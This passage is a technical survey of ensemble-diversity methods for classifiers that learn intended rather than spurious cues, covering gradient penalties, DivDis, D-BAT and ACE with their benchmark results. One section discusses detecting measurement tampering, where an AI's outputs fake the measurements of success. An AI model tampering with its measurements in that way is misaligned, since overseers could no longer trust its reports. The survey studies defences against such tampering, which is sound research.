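The BatchEnsemble results are a partial test of whether reparametrisation explains the small loss of accuracy. BatchEnsemble members have fewer ways to reparametrise themselves, so if this explanation were right, WeightCos should have reduced their accuracy more. Instead, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it improved calibration without reducing ordinary accuracy. This is some evidence against the explanation, but we don't know whether the members' predictions became more different.

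Kernel repulsion between weights also caused little loss of accuracy, while repulsion between outputs somewhat lowered the accuracy of D'Angelo and Fortuin's CIFAR-10 ensembles. A badly chosen λ is a less likely explanation here, because the theory fixes the strength of the repulsion, though the repulsion can still be weak once the ensemble members are far apart.

A weight penalty that is hard to satisfy without changing behaviour also supports the inference. In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, Şuteu and Şerban (2026) train members that share almost all their weights. Each member has its own final layer and its own scale factors, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how strongly it uses each feature. The penalty favours scale factors that differ between members, and a temperature setting controls how much they differ. At very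 low temperatures, only one member uses each feature. A member can't easily use the next layer to undo a change of scale, because all members share that layer's main weights.

Here, differences in weights did go with differences in predictions. As Şuteu and Şerban varied the temperature, the cosine between members' scale factors and the Jensen gap had a correlation of about 0.85 in absolute value. But more difference was not always better, since a large image network on CIFAR-100 had its best combination of accuracy and calibration at an intermediate temperature. Gillis and Spadon's covariance penalty likewise worked best at an intermediate strength. So a weight penalty that changes predictions seems subject to the usual trade-off.

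To settle this for ordinary networks, an experiment would need to raise λ until the weights clearly move, then measure both accuracy and disagreement. If neither changed, the reason would probably be reparametrisation. If the weights hardly moved, either the penalty was too weak or the weights were already dissimilar.

### Pushing only while the loss stays low

A fixed λ leaves the cost to be discovered after training. The alternative is to decide on an acceptable loss first and push the weights only while training stays within it. de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, use such a limit, though they reward large weights instead of different ones. For a network with d weights, the reward is

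R(w) = (1/d) Σₖ log(wₖ²)

Each training step lowers the classification or prediction loss, and it also increases R only if that loss is at or below a limit τ. The members train separately, and nothing in the method compares them. They could in theory all reach the same weights, but de Mathelin and colleagues never saw this happen, because random starting weights and random batches kept their weights different.

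The idea is that weights can grow most where the training data hardly use them. For a linear network, under simplifying assumptions, de Mathelin and colleagues show that the variance of weight k across members is

max(Cδτ / sₖ² − θₖ², 0)

where sₖ² is the average square of input k in the training data, θₖ is that input's weight in an exact solution, and C and δ are positive constants. An input with an average square of 0.01 gets a first term 100 times as large as an input with an average square of 1. If a new picture strongly activates the normally quiet input, the members' large and varied weights give widely different predictions.

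The test task was counting vehicles in traffic-camera images. Each ensemble had five networks, and the limit on validation loss was set 25 per cent above an ordinary ensemble's. The table gives the negative log-likelihood, a loss that is high when predictions are confident and wrong.

| Change in the images | Familiar images, ordinary ensemble | Familiar images, large weights | Shifted images, ordinary ensemble | Shifted images, large weights |
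|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cameras | 1.03 | 1.18 | 6.04 | 3.64 |
| A bus blocking the view | 0.89 | 1.06 | 3.66 | 2.99 |
| Rain on the lens | 1.25 | 1.27 | 2.25 | 2.33 |

On the new cameras, a loss of 0.15 on familiar images came with an improvement of 2.4 on shifted ones. Kernel repulsion and negative correlation helped less, reaching 5.05 and 5.97 on the shifted images. With rain on the lens, the large weights gave no improvement on this measure.

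Classification was harder. The method failed at first, because the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, produces confident predictions when scores are large. Convolutional layers, the standard layers in image networks, also left too few weights free to grow. De Mathelin and colleagues switched to squared error and, for CIFAR-10, applied the method only to small networks on top of a frozen one. On the clothing pictures, accuracy fell from 89.2 to 87.2 per cent, while the score for detecting handwritten digits as unfamiliar rose from 62.7 to 97.4 out of 100. Most of that gain came from the switch to squared error, since an ensemble with squared error and no push on the weights already scored 93.0, with an accuracy of 88.6 per cent.

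These gains are in recognising unfamiliar inputs, which is easier than producing a member that uses the intended cue. A linear classifier might have one weight *a* for colour and one weight *b* for muzzle shape. On the lions and huskies, where the two cues are completely correlated, any pair with *a* + *b* = 1 fits perfectly. If both weights are positive after the initial fit, as they usually will be from small random starts, R is highest at (0.5, 0.5), and every member drifts towards the same even mixture. If one weight is negative, the pair can diverge towards values like (11, −10), which use colour correctly but count muzzle shape as evidence for the wrong class.

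The same switch could control a penalty on similarity, with a separate limit on training loss for each member. These limits, set in advance, would restrict how much the penalty could raise that loss, but accuracy on new photographs could still fall. They would not stop training from satisfying the penalty by rescaling hidden units, because rescaling doesn't change the loss.

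## What if the penalty compares how classifiers use the image?

A penalty can also compare how the members' outputs respond to changes in the picture. For a classifier f and a picture x, the input gradient ∇f(x) has one number per pixel, the rate at which the output rises as that pixel gets brighter. This differs from the gradient used to update a network during training, which has one number per weight. If a classifier relies on the muzzle, most of the large numbers in its input gradient should be around the muzzle.

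Reparametrisation can't change the input gradient at x, because it leaves the output the same on every input, including those right next to x. The small network that computes ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) has the input gradient (1, −1) at (3, 2), and so do the versions with swapped and rescaled units.

### Pushing input gradients apart

Teney and colleagues train all the members together on the loss

Σᵢ L(gᵢ) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇gᵢ(xₖ) · ∇gⱼ(xₖ)

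Here L(gᵢ) is the classification loss of member i, and gᵢ(xₖ) is the highest class score it gives to training picture xₖ. The dot product is large when the same changes to the picture would raise both members' scores, and zero when the two gradients are at right angles.

The penalty uses only training pictures, but it affects what the members do elsewhere. For a picture x close to a training picture xₖ, a first-order expansion gives

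gᵢ(x) ≈ gᵢ(xₖ) + (x − xₖ) · ∇gᵢ(xₖ)

The classification loss makes the first term nearly the same for every member. The second term differs between members with different gradients, and it grows with the distance from xₖ. In the three-number pictures, the step from a training lion (1, 1, 1) to a white lion (−1, −1, 1) is (−2, −2, 0). The output of the left-patch colour classifier, with gradient (1, 0, 0), goes from 1 to 1 − 2 = −1, so it predicts "husky". The output of the muzzle classifier, with gradient (0, 0, 1), stays at 1. The expansion is exact for linear classifiers like these, but for a deep network it is reliable only near the training picture.

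Ordinary networks used only the digit in the four-block collages, but this penalty produced members that used each of the other blocks. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best member on each cue test, averaged over five runs.

| Members trained | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| 32 | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 96 | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |

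These scores are too high to be the result of lucky selection. Each test set has 10,240 collages, so the best of 32 networks guessing at random would reach only about 51 per cent. The members also specialised. The one that did best on house numbers scored about 51 per cent on digits and on photographs. But most members of a large set still used the easier blocks, which is why adding members helped with the harder ones.

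### Average, ensemble and best member

Teney and colleagues also used two datasets of real pictures. In biased activity recognition, a classifier names one of six activities. Each activity has a typical setting in training, such as climbing on rock, and a different one in the test, such as climbing on ice. PACS contains seven kinds of object in four styles (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches), and a classifier trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth. For both datasets, the members were small networks on top of a frozen image network, and the penalty compared gradients with respect to that network's features, multiplied by the features. The PACS figures are averages over the four choices of test style, and every row used 64 members.

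| Task | Average member (%) | Ensemble (%) | Best member (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, no penalty | 62.0 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| Activities, gradient penalty | 64.4 | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| PACS, no penalty | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.9 |
| PACS, gradient penalty | 82.9 | 82.5 | 84.2 |

On the activities, the best member beat the average by 2.9 points without the penalty and 2.7 with it. This gap should have widened if the penalty had helped mainly by making the members more varied. Teney and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushes every member away from the simplest solution, and that more complex solutions happen to suit this task. Penalties that don't compare members did almost as well. With one that discourages large class scores, the members averaged 64.3 per cent and the best reached 67.0. On PACS, the gap between the best member and the average did widen with the penalty, from 0.9 to 1.3 points.

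The best-member column assumes perfect selection, because Teney and colleagues used the test labels to pick the best member. On the activities, they also used those labels to set λ, as they found no reliable way to set it without them. They defend using the test labels as a way to show what a good selection method could achieve. To check that the best members were not merely lucky, they took those that did best on PACS art paintings and tested them on detecting horses and people in another collection of photographs. The member trained with the penalty scored 79.7 out of 100, and the one trained without it scored 74.6.

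In Armstrong's plan, a person chooses between the classifiers using a few labels, which is realistic only if their accuracies are far apart. Separating a member with 67.1 per cent accuracy from one with 64.4 per cent by two standard errors takes about 2,500 labels for each, if they are tested on different random photographs. On the collages, about 16 labels each would separate a house-number specialist with 82 per cent accuracy from a member at chance.

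### Local independence

The idea of comparing input gradients is older than the collages. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, call two classifiers f and g locally independent at x if the small change to x that raises g the most leaves f unchanged. For very small changes this means ∇f(x) · ∇g(x) = 0, and their penalty is the average of cos²(∇f(x), ∇g(x)) over the training inputs. If we add tiny random noise to x, independent and equally strong for each input number, the correlation between the resulting changes in f and g equals the cosine between their gradients.

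Ross and colleagues trained ensembles of small networks on five standard tabular datasets and measured the probability that an ensemble scores a random positive case above a random negative one. When they split the training and test cases at random, the penalty raised this probability by at most 0.03 compared with using different random starts. They then trained on the half of the cases nearest the centre of the data and tested on cases from the outer half. Here the penalty raised the probability from 0.92 to 0.96 on one dataset and from 0.87 to 0.96 on another, but by no more than 0.01 on the other three. They used cases from the outer half to choose λ and the number of ensemble members, so these results also rely on some labelled data from the shifted distribution.

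In a larger test, classifiers predicted deaths in hospital from the records of intensive-care patients. When they were trained on more than a million patient visits, the score was 0.750 with or without the penalty. With only 1,000 visits, the penalty raised the score from 0.684 to 0.711, and the next best method reached 0.697. This fits the idea that more rules can fit a small training set.

### Repulsion between gradients

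Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2023), in *Input-Gradient Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles*, kept the kernel repulsion that D'Angelo and Fortuin had used between weights, but measured closeness by input gradients. For each training picture, they take the gradient of the score for the correct class and scale it to length one, because it shrinks towards zero as a network becomes confident. Two members' closeness is the average over training pictures of

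exp[−(s − s′)ᵀ M (s − s′) / 2h]

where s and s′ are the scaled gradients and h sets the range of the repulsion. The matrix M sets how much each direction counts. In one version all directions count equally. In another, M weights each direction by how much the training pictures vary along it, which repels the members most strongly in the directions of greatest variation.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks, averaged over five runs.

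| Ensemble | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 | 78.1 | 81.8 | 54.3 |
| Repulsion between weights | 96.2 | 78.0 | 81.7 | 54.2 |
| Repulsion between outputs | 95.8 | 77.1 | 80.1 | 51.9 |
| Squared cosine of gradients | 96.4 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 54.4 |
| Gradient repulsion, equal directions | 96.3 | 78.0 | 82.1 | 54.1 |
| Gradient repulsion, weighted directions | 96.1 | 80.5 | 81.4 | 56.1 |

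Making the gradients different was not enough to help with corrupted photographs, where neither the squared cosine penalty nor repulsion that treated all directions equally did noticeably better than an ordinary ensemble. Repulsion helped only when it also favoured the directions in which real pictures vary. Favouring those directions doesn't account for the whole gain either, since an ordinary ensemble whose first layer favours them, with no repulsion, reached 78.7 per cent on corrupted CIFAR-10. Trinh and colleagues think the two effects reinforce each other. These scores are for whole ensembles on blurred or noisy photographs and don't show which cues the members used.

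### Two colour classifiers again

For a linear classifier, the input gradient is the weight vector for every picture. The classifiers w = (1, 0, 0) and v = (0, 1, 0), which use the colour of the left and right patches respectively, therefore have input gradients at right angles. A gradient penalty gives this pair the same score as a colour classifier paired with a muzzle classifier. So the gradient penalty deals with reparametrisation, but it fails in the same way as the weight penalty when both patches carry the same colour evidence.

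Like the distance penalty, the dot-product version can even give the wrong pair a lower penalty than the right pair. Changing the two colour classifiers to (11, −10, 0) and (−10, 11, 0) lowers the dot product from 0 to −220.

Ross and colleagues note that a picture made of D numbers has room for D gradients that are all at right angles to one another. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, D is 3,072, so there is room for 3,072 such gradients, each from a different classifier.

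Trained networks do behave this way. When Teney and colleagues trained the collage networks one after another, each new network used another pixel of the digit instead of moving to a different block. They had to train the members together to avoid this. In the hospital data, the two members of one ensemble divided the main measurements between them. Ordinary networks had associated high creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, with somewhat lower risk, while one of the two members associated it with higher risk, as doctors do. The doctors who reviewed the results found this useful because it showed that creatinine, blood urea and urine output overlap as signs of failing organs. But members that detect the same illness from different tests are much like w and v.

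The success on the collages also depended on the experimental setup. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, repeated the experiment with smoother images and a smaller network. With eight members, the dot-product penalty reached only 50.5 per cent on photographs and 53.5 per cent on house numbers, compared with 82.1 per cent on house numbers before. It took 128 members to get results similar to the original ones. Pictures of the gradients showed members that each relied on one or a few pixels.

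### Counting only changes that real pictures show

Part of the problem is that most changes to the pixels never occur in real photographs. Suppose a picture consists of two numbers: a colour *c* and another that is zero in every real photograph. Classifiers with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have gradients at right angles, yet both output *c* on every real photograph. Ross and colleagues describe this problem and suggest comparing the gradients after projecting them onto the directions in which real inputs vary.

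In the three-number example, this comparison can also detect that the two colour classifiers are similar. If the available pictures show only single-coloured animals, with shape independent of colour, the left and right patches always change together. Projection turns the gradients of w and v into the same vector, (½, ½, 0), so their cosine is 1 and the penalty is at its maximum. The muzzle classifier's gradient stays at (0, 0, 1), at right angles to both.

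But the result depends on the pictures. If they are only the training lions and huskies, all three gradients become (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so the penalty doesn't distinguish colour from shape. w and v are at right angles again if the pictures include many two-coloured animals.

*Predicting is not Understanding* uses a softer version, because strict projection made its networks too hard to train. It adds a second penalty on each member,

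‖proj(∇f(x)) − ∇f(x)‖²

where proj is the projection onto directions in which real pictures vary. A separate model learns these directions from unlabelled pictures, which in the collage experiment covered every combination of the four blocks. With eight members, the best accuracy rose to 85.1 per cent on house numbers and 62.1 on photographs. A final round of training, in which each member saw only the parts of the picture it used most, raised these to 90.9 and 67.4, close to the highest accuracy this kind of network can reach. The method worked well with 4 to 24 members and broke down beyond that, which matches an estimate that the collages vary in about 24 independent directions.

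### Do shared features help?

A pretrained network can turn thousands of pixels into a shorter list of features, and the penalty can compare the classifiers' gradients with respect to those features. If only one feature encoded colour, two linear classifiers that both relied purely on colour could not have gradients at right angles. But in a real network, several features may encode colour. In the follow-up by Teney and colleagues, good results on collages passed through a frozen ResNet-18 still required both penalties.

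The extractor also has to stay frozen. If training can change it, it can encode colour in two features, and each member can use a different copy. The members then satisfy the penalty without using any new cue.

In the most informative test of weight penalties, classifiers labelled tissue images from different hospitals as tumour or normal. The members were linear classifiers on frozen features, so their gradients were equal to their weights and the gradient penalty was the same as the squared cosine weight penalty. The table shows the accuracy of the best of 12 members on images from a hospital not used in training.

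| Training | Best member (%) |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 68.4 |
| Squared cosine penalty | 74.6 |
| Squared cosine after projection | 81.6 |

A plain weight penalty therefore helped here, and it helped much more when the comparison was limited to directions in which the features vary. These figures are for the first of ten pretrained networks, which was one of the most favourable. Across all ten, the plain penalty's effect ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.2, while the penalty with projection gave gains of 0.1 to 13.2 points. The best member was again chosen using the test labels, but a small labelled sample would have worked nearly as well, because accuracy on 1 per cent of the test images (fewer than 1,000) had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the whole test set.

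Members can also use different parts of an image and still give the same answers. When three members answered yes-or-no questions about photographs, the penalty lowered the correlation between the image regions they used from 0.68 to 0.57, but the best member's accuracy on questions with unusual answers rose only from 66.5 to 67.1 per cent. Adding the penalty on unrealistic directions raised that accuracy to 72.5 per cent, although the regions were no more different, with a correlation of 0.59.

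### Cost and more recent work

The penalty is made of gradients, so training requires second derivatives, which measure how those gradients change with the weights. Ross and colleagues found that training took about 1.5 times as long as for an ordinary ensemble. For Trinh and colleagues it took about three times as long, at 101 seconds instead of 31 for each pass through CIFAR-100. The extra computation is small when the members are small networks on a frozen extractor, and Teney and colleagues ran all their original experiments on one laptop. Ross and colleagues got consistent results with ReLU and similar activation functions, but not with sigmoid or tanh, which flatten out for large inputs.

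Some researchers have recently compared what happens inside the networks instead. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* mentions that gradient penalties were used earlier to resist deliberately altered inputs, but it relies on its layer-by-layer penalty. Yunis, whose forbidden directions had barely helped the ImageNet networks, also tried penalising the CKA between each new network's hidden layers and those of an earlier one. Shuffling the units can't lower this penalty. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 35.7 per cent with the penalty, up from 29.8 per cent with ordinary random starts.

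The same penalty did not help language models. Yunis trained ensembles of six models on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia, where the loss was 7.69 with the penalty and 7.68 without it. The penalty made the members' hidden layers dissimilar, as intended, but the gradients of the language loss at those layers were as similar between members as without it. Yunis takes this as a sign that the models had rearranged their hidden layers and kept making much the same predictions. In the image networks, both kinds of similarity fell.

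## What if the penalty compares answers on unlabelled images?

Armstrong's third way to get a varied set is to train classifiers that agree on lions and huskies but differ on other, unlabelled pictures. This can be done by adding λ times the classifiers' agreement on the unlabelled pictures to their ordinary losses on the labelled photographs. Changing the weights without changing the classifiers' outputs can't lower this penalty. Unlike a gradient penalty, it also doesn't depend on how the classifiers respond very close to the training pictures. If the unlabelled set contains white lions and yellow-brown huskies, the penalty compares the classifiers on those animals directly.

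### Three losses

Let p and q be the probabilities of "lion" that two members give for an unlabelled picture.

DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, minimises the mutual information between the members' answers:

I = Σₐ Σ_b P(a, b) ln[P(a, b) / (P₁(a) P₂(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that the first member answers *a* and the second answers *b*, averaged over the unlabelled pictures, and P₁ and P₂ are the members' separate averages. The result is zero when one member's answer doesn't help predict the other's. This resembles the covariance condition for linear classifiers, but it is measured directly on the outputs. DivDis uses independence rather than plain disagreement because a classifier and its opposite disagree on everything while using the same features. An optional second term keeps each member's share of "lion" answers near an expected value, so that no member calls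 every unlabelled animal a lion.

D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, minimises the average of

−ln[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

The bracketed term is the probability that the members disagree if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. The loss reaches zero only when they are certain to disagree on every unlabelled image. Pagliardini and colleagues train the first member normally, then train the second against it, because training both at once was unstable.

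ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, demands disagreement on only some of the pictures. A program finds the k pictures with the highest (1 − p)q, where the first member is most likely to answer "husky" and the second "lion". It trains the members towards those answers, and does the same in the other direction for the k pictures with the highest p(1 − q):

(1/k) Σ [−ln(1 − p) − ln q] + (1/k) Σ [−ln p − ln(1 − q)]

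Each sum includes only its own k images, so the small differences left by random initialisation grow where they are already largest. The program gradually raises k from zero during training.

### Ten photographs

Suppose the unlabelled batch contains four yellow-brown lions, four white huskies, one white lion and one yellow-brown husky. The first member classifies by colour, and both members assign 99 per cent probability to the label they choose for each image. The table gives the three losses for four possible second members, with k = 1 for ACE. The "arbitrary split" member labels two of the five yellow-brown animals and two of the five white ones as lions.

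| Second member | Disagreements | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour again | 0 | 0.60 | 3.92 | 9.23 |
| Shape | 2 | 0.18 | 3.14 | 0.04 |
| Arbitrary split | 5 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.04 |
| Colour reversed | 10 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

All three losses score the shape classifier better than a second copy of the colour classifier. But DivDis scores the arbitrary split better than the shape classifier, D-BAT scores reversed colour best, and ACE gives all three the same score. The classification loss therefore has to rule out the wrong candidates. It can do this fairly well when the unlabelled yellow-brown lions look like the labelled ones, because a member that calls the unlabelled lions huskies will then tend to get the labelled lions wrong too.

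### The mix rate

The mix rate, as Daniels and colleagues call it, is the share of unlabelled images on which the cues disagree. It is 0.2 in this batch. If it were 0.5, with half the animals yellow-brown and lions making up half of each colour, shape would be independent of colour and would have a DivDis loss of zero. If it were 1, shape would be the exact reverse of colour, so D-BAT would give it the best score and DivDis would penalise it as heavily as a copy of colour.

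The value of 0.5 for DivDis assumes balanced cues. If one cue indicates "lion" in a share *a* of the pictures and the other in a share *b*, they are independent only when the mix rate is

*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*

With 90 per cent for both, this is 0.18.

ACE needs only a lower bound on the mix rate, and this bound sets k. The shape classifier has the lowest possible loss as long as k doesn't exceed the number of pictures that belong in each direction. Setting k = 2 would require two white lions, but the batch of ten has only one, so the shape classifier's loss would rise from 0.04 to about 4.6.

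Daniels and colleagues prove these conditions for all three losses, but note that giving the right classifiers the lowest loss is not enough to find them. Ordinary training also gives them the lowest loss, since it does so for every classifier that fits the labels.

### Experiments at different mix rates

Daniels and colleagues tested the methods on six datasets with two completely correlated cues in the labelled data:

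- points on a grid
- handwritten digits joined to clothing
- handwritten digits joined to vehicles
- birds on land or water
- celebrity photographs in which hair colour goes with gender
- pairs of sentences in which negation words go with contradiction

They varied the mix rate from 0.1 to 1 and trained two members three times in each setting. ACE with a lower bound of 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1, and ACE with a bound of 0.5 did best at 0.5 and above. The 0.5 version did poorly when the mix rate was below 0.5, and the 0.1 version lost accuracy as the rate rose. DivDis peaked at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as the theory predicts. The comparison used test labels to decide which member to score on which cue, so it measures whether the set contained the right classifiers but doesn't test how to choose between them.

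*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, an earlier comparison by a separate group, supports the results for the two older methods. It found the same best mix rates on digits joined to vehicles, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other rates. Changing the penalty strength or adding members did not recover the lost accuracy. In a simpler problem with two cues and a mix rate of 1, DivDis's second classifier was an even mixture of the cues, because that mixture disagrees with the first classifier on half the points.

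Daniels and colleagues also used the original bird photographs, in which a few labelled birds appear on the wrong background. The worst-group column gives accuracy on the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background.

| Training | Bird (%) | Background (%) | Bird, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
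| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

ACE's lead over DivDis on birds is within the variation between runs, but its lead on backgrounds is large, and its two members separated the cues more cleanly. D-BAT improved to 89.6 per cent on birds when the other member was trained on background labels, probably because the bird classifier then had a purer background classifier to disagree with.

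An engineer rarely knows the mix rate in advance. Daniels and colleagues suggest training with several bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't sharply raise the loss on held-out data. This gave a strong signal on the artificial pictures and a moderate one on the real photographs, but they used test results to decide what counted as a sharp rise.

Nobody outside the project appears to have published a comparison that includes ACE. The paper describes the method as patent pending, and two of its six authors, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, work at Aligned AI, which partly funded the research.

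### Measurement tampering

The tampering tasks described earlier come from two of the four text datasets that Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. One dataset is about guarding a diamond in a vault, and the other consists of generated stories. Daniels and colleagues set ACE's bound to 0.1, close to the true share of fake successes, and trained the members to disagree only in the direction that tampering produces.

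The specialised detector that beat ACE on both tasks learns from cases where the measurements contradict one another. It scored 0.985 on the diamond task and 0.961 on the stories (1 is perfect). DivDis beat the simple baselines on both tasks but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories.

ACE had a good deal of help in these tests. Daniels and colleagues knew roughly how common tampering was and which way the members should disagree. The untrusted examples were also harder than the trusted ones throughout, so members could disagree about difficult cases instead of about tampering. The method also needs a trusted set on which the measurements are always right. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Benchmarks for Measurement Tampering Detection* doubted that anyone could build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want advanced AI to do.

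### Can one cue satisfy all three losses?

Two colour classifiers can be mistaken for a colour classifier and a shape classifier if the unlabelled animals have unusual colours. On the earlier colour scale, the labelled huskies are below 0.2 and the labelled lions are above 0.8. One classifier could answer "lion" above 0.5. The other could answer "lion" between 0.25 and 0.5 and above 0.75, and "husky" everywhere else. Both would get every labelled photograph right.

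If the unlabelled colours are spread evenly, these classifiers disagree on half the pictures, equally often in each direction, and their answers are statistically independent. DivDis therefore gives the pair a perfect score, and so does ACE with any bound up to 0.5. D-BAT gives the pair the same score it would give colour and shape at a mix rate of 0.5. The second rule needs three cuts instead of one, so simplicity bias makes it less likely to be learned, but a shape rule may be even more complex.

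The two ordinary thresholds compared earlier, at 0.25 and 0.75, disagree in only one direction. Their mutual information is 0.08, compared with 0.69 for identical classifiers, so DivDis would treat them as nearly independent. The standard form of ACE would penalise them because they never disagree in the other direction. A second form, which Daniels and colleagues used on the three more realistic datasets, pools the two directions, so it would not penalise them.

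#### Arbitrary splits

Members can also divide the unlabelled pictures in ways that match no cue a person would recognise. With four pictures, seven members could answer RWRW, RRWW, RWWR, WRWR, WWRR, WRRW and WWWW, where R is a right answer and W is a wrong one. Any two members agree on at most two pictures, yet none is right more than half the time. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* proves that 2*n* − 1 members can fail like this on *n* pictures.

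Real training seldom produces such patterns, because networks are biased towards some rules over others. The classifiers that DivDis and D-BAT found still followed their networks' biases, so the methods' success depends on the network. On images of birds with completely correlated backgrounds, switching from the best pretrained network to the second best lowered the score by 10 to 20 points. D-BAT with the second-best network scored 57.1 per cent in the worst group with either two members or five, so adding members didn't make up the difference.

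#### Reversed order and unsure answers

Reversing the order of items within each class lowers all three losses here. A commenter under *Different Way Classifiers Can Be Diverse* warned about this trick. Suppose the first member gives "lion" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to two lions, and 0.4 and 0.1 to two huskies. The second member either gives the same probabilities or swaps the two values within each class.

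| Second member | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order | 0.059 | 1.22 | 2.85 |
| Order reversed within each class | 0.013 | 0.87 | 2.04 |

Every decision stays the same in both rows. D-BAT and ACE can't reach zero this way, because they require confident, opposite answers. DivDis can reach it even more easily, since its mutual information is zero if one member gives a probability of 0.5 to every unlabelled image. Daniels and colleagues point out that DivDis has no term that discourages unsure answers.

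These smooth losses also differ from the number of disagreements, which training can't optimise directly because it changes in jumps. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that two other disagreement losses can reach their best value without producing the most disagreement possible, and note that D-BAT's loss has no guarantee against this either. Their replacement loss found more disagreement in almost 80 per cent of their tests. More disagreement helps detect when a model will fail on new data, but when the mix rate is well below 1, it can take a member further from the intended cue.

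### What the unlabelled pictures must contain

One remedy in the colour example is to collect unlabelled photographs of animals whose colours are typical of the training set but whose shapes don't match those colours. The labelled photographs fix a colour classifier's answers on these new ones, so a second classifier that disagrees must be using something other than colour. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a version of this for two yes-or-no cues. If the first classifier uses only colour, D-BAT's second classifier uses only shape. The proof depends on unlabelled examples that combine the cues in new ways.

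The unlabelled pictures must also be otherwise hard to tell apart from the labelled ones. If all the unlabelled pictures came from a different camera, the second member could use colour on the labelled pictures and reverse its answers whenever it detected the new camera. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two sets apart is easier than learning another cue.

To test how much the choice of images matters, they took the unlabelled set either from the test distribution or from another source, such as digits joined to frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the better of two members. On the first two tasks, classifying the test images required the cue that ordinarily trained classifiers don't use.

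| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled set like the test | D-BAT, unlabelled set from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |
| Tumours, new hospital | 80.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 |

The right unlabelled set also depends on which cue the first member learns. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* describes a test with two sets, each built to contradict the rule that a different kind of network tends to learn. With one set, D-BAT reached 89.2 per cent using a plain fully connected network and 56.7 using ResNet-18. With the other, the plain network fell to 55.4 and ResNet-18 rose to 77.0.

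Damaged copies of the training images are easier to obtain but don't meet these requirements. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes ensemble members that agree on clear images and disagree on blurred ones, in order to detect unfamiliar inputs. A blurred lion is still a yellow-brown lion, so blurring doesn't set colour against shape. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a version of D-BAT that needs no separate unlabelled set, but when colour and shape are completely correlated, the labelled photographs contain no animals on which they conflict.

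Comparing answers can work where comparing gradients fails, if the set of unlabelled images is suitable. *Diversify and Disambiguate* reports results on the four-block collages, using unlabelled collages in which the blocks vary independently. The table shows the best member's percentage accuracy on each cue test.

| Method and picture size | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
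| Gradient penalty, 16 members, 16 × 16 | 96.6 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 58.4 |
| DivDis, 4 members, 16 × 16 | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| Gradient penalty, 16 members, 32 × 32 | 99.8 | 49.6 | 52.0 | 49.7 |
| DivDis, 4 members, 32 × 32 | 96.5 | 73.0 | 69.2 | 52.7 |

On the larger pictures, the gradient penalty found only the digit. DivDis still found two of the other three blocks, though its accuracy on the photograph was barely above chance.

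### Choosing a member with a few labels

The most useful pictures to label are those on which the members disagree. When two members give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, and the label shows which. If the intended classifier is right on 90 per cent of the disputed pictures, choosing the member that matches most of five labels gives the wrong one less than 1 per cent of the time. At a mix rate of 0.2, it would take about 25 labels to get five disputed pictures by labelling at random.

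DivDis selects images this way. On bird images whose backgrounds were completely correlated with the label, 16 new labels were enough to find a member with 82.4 per cent accuracy in the worst group. Selecting between two ordinary networks in the same way gave 36.0 per cent, because neither network used the bird. With four labels, DivDis still beat two methods that retrained on 128. A person may be able to choose a member without new labels. On images that joined digits to vehicles, a map of the regions each member used in a single training image showed which one relied on the vehicle.

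Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) tested this second step on a larger scale with language models in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*. They trained reward models with 100 members on one shared network. They then weighted each member in proportion to e^(−errors) on a few labelled examples, so a member with one error would count about seven times as much as a member with three. With one to five examples for each new task, this improved accuracy by 20 per cent across 32 sets of personal preferences.

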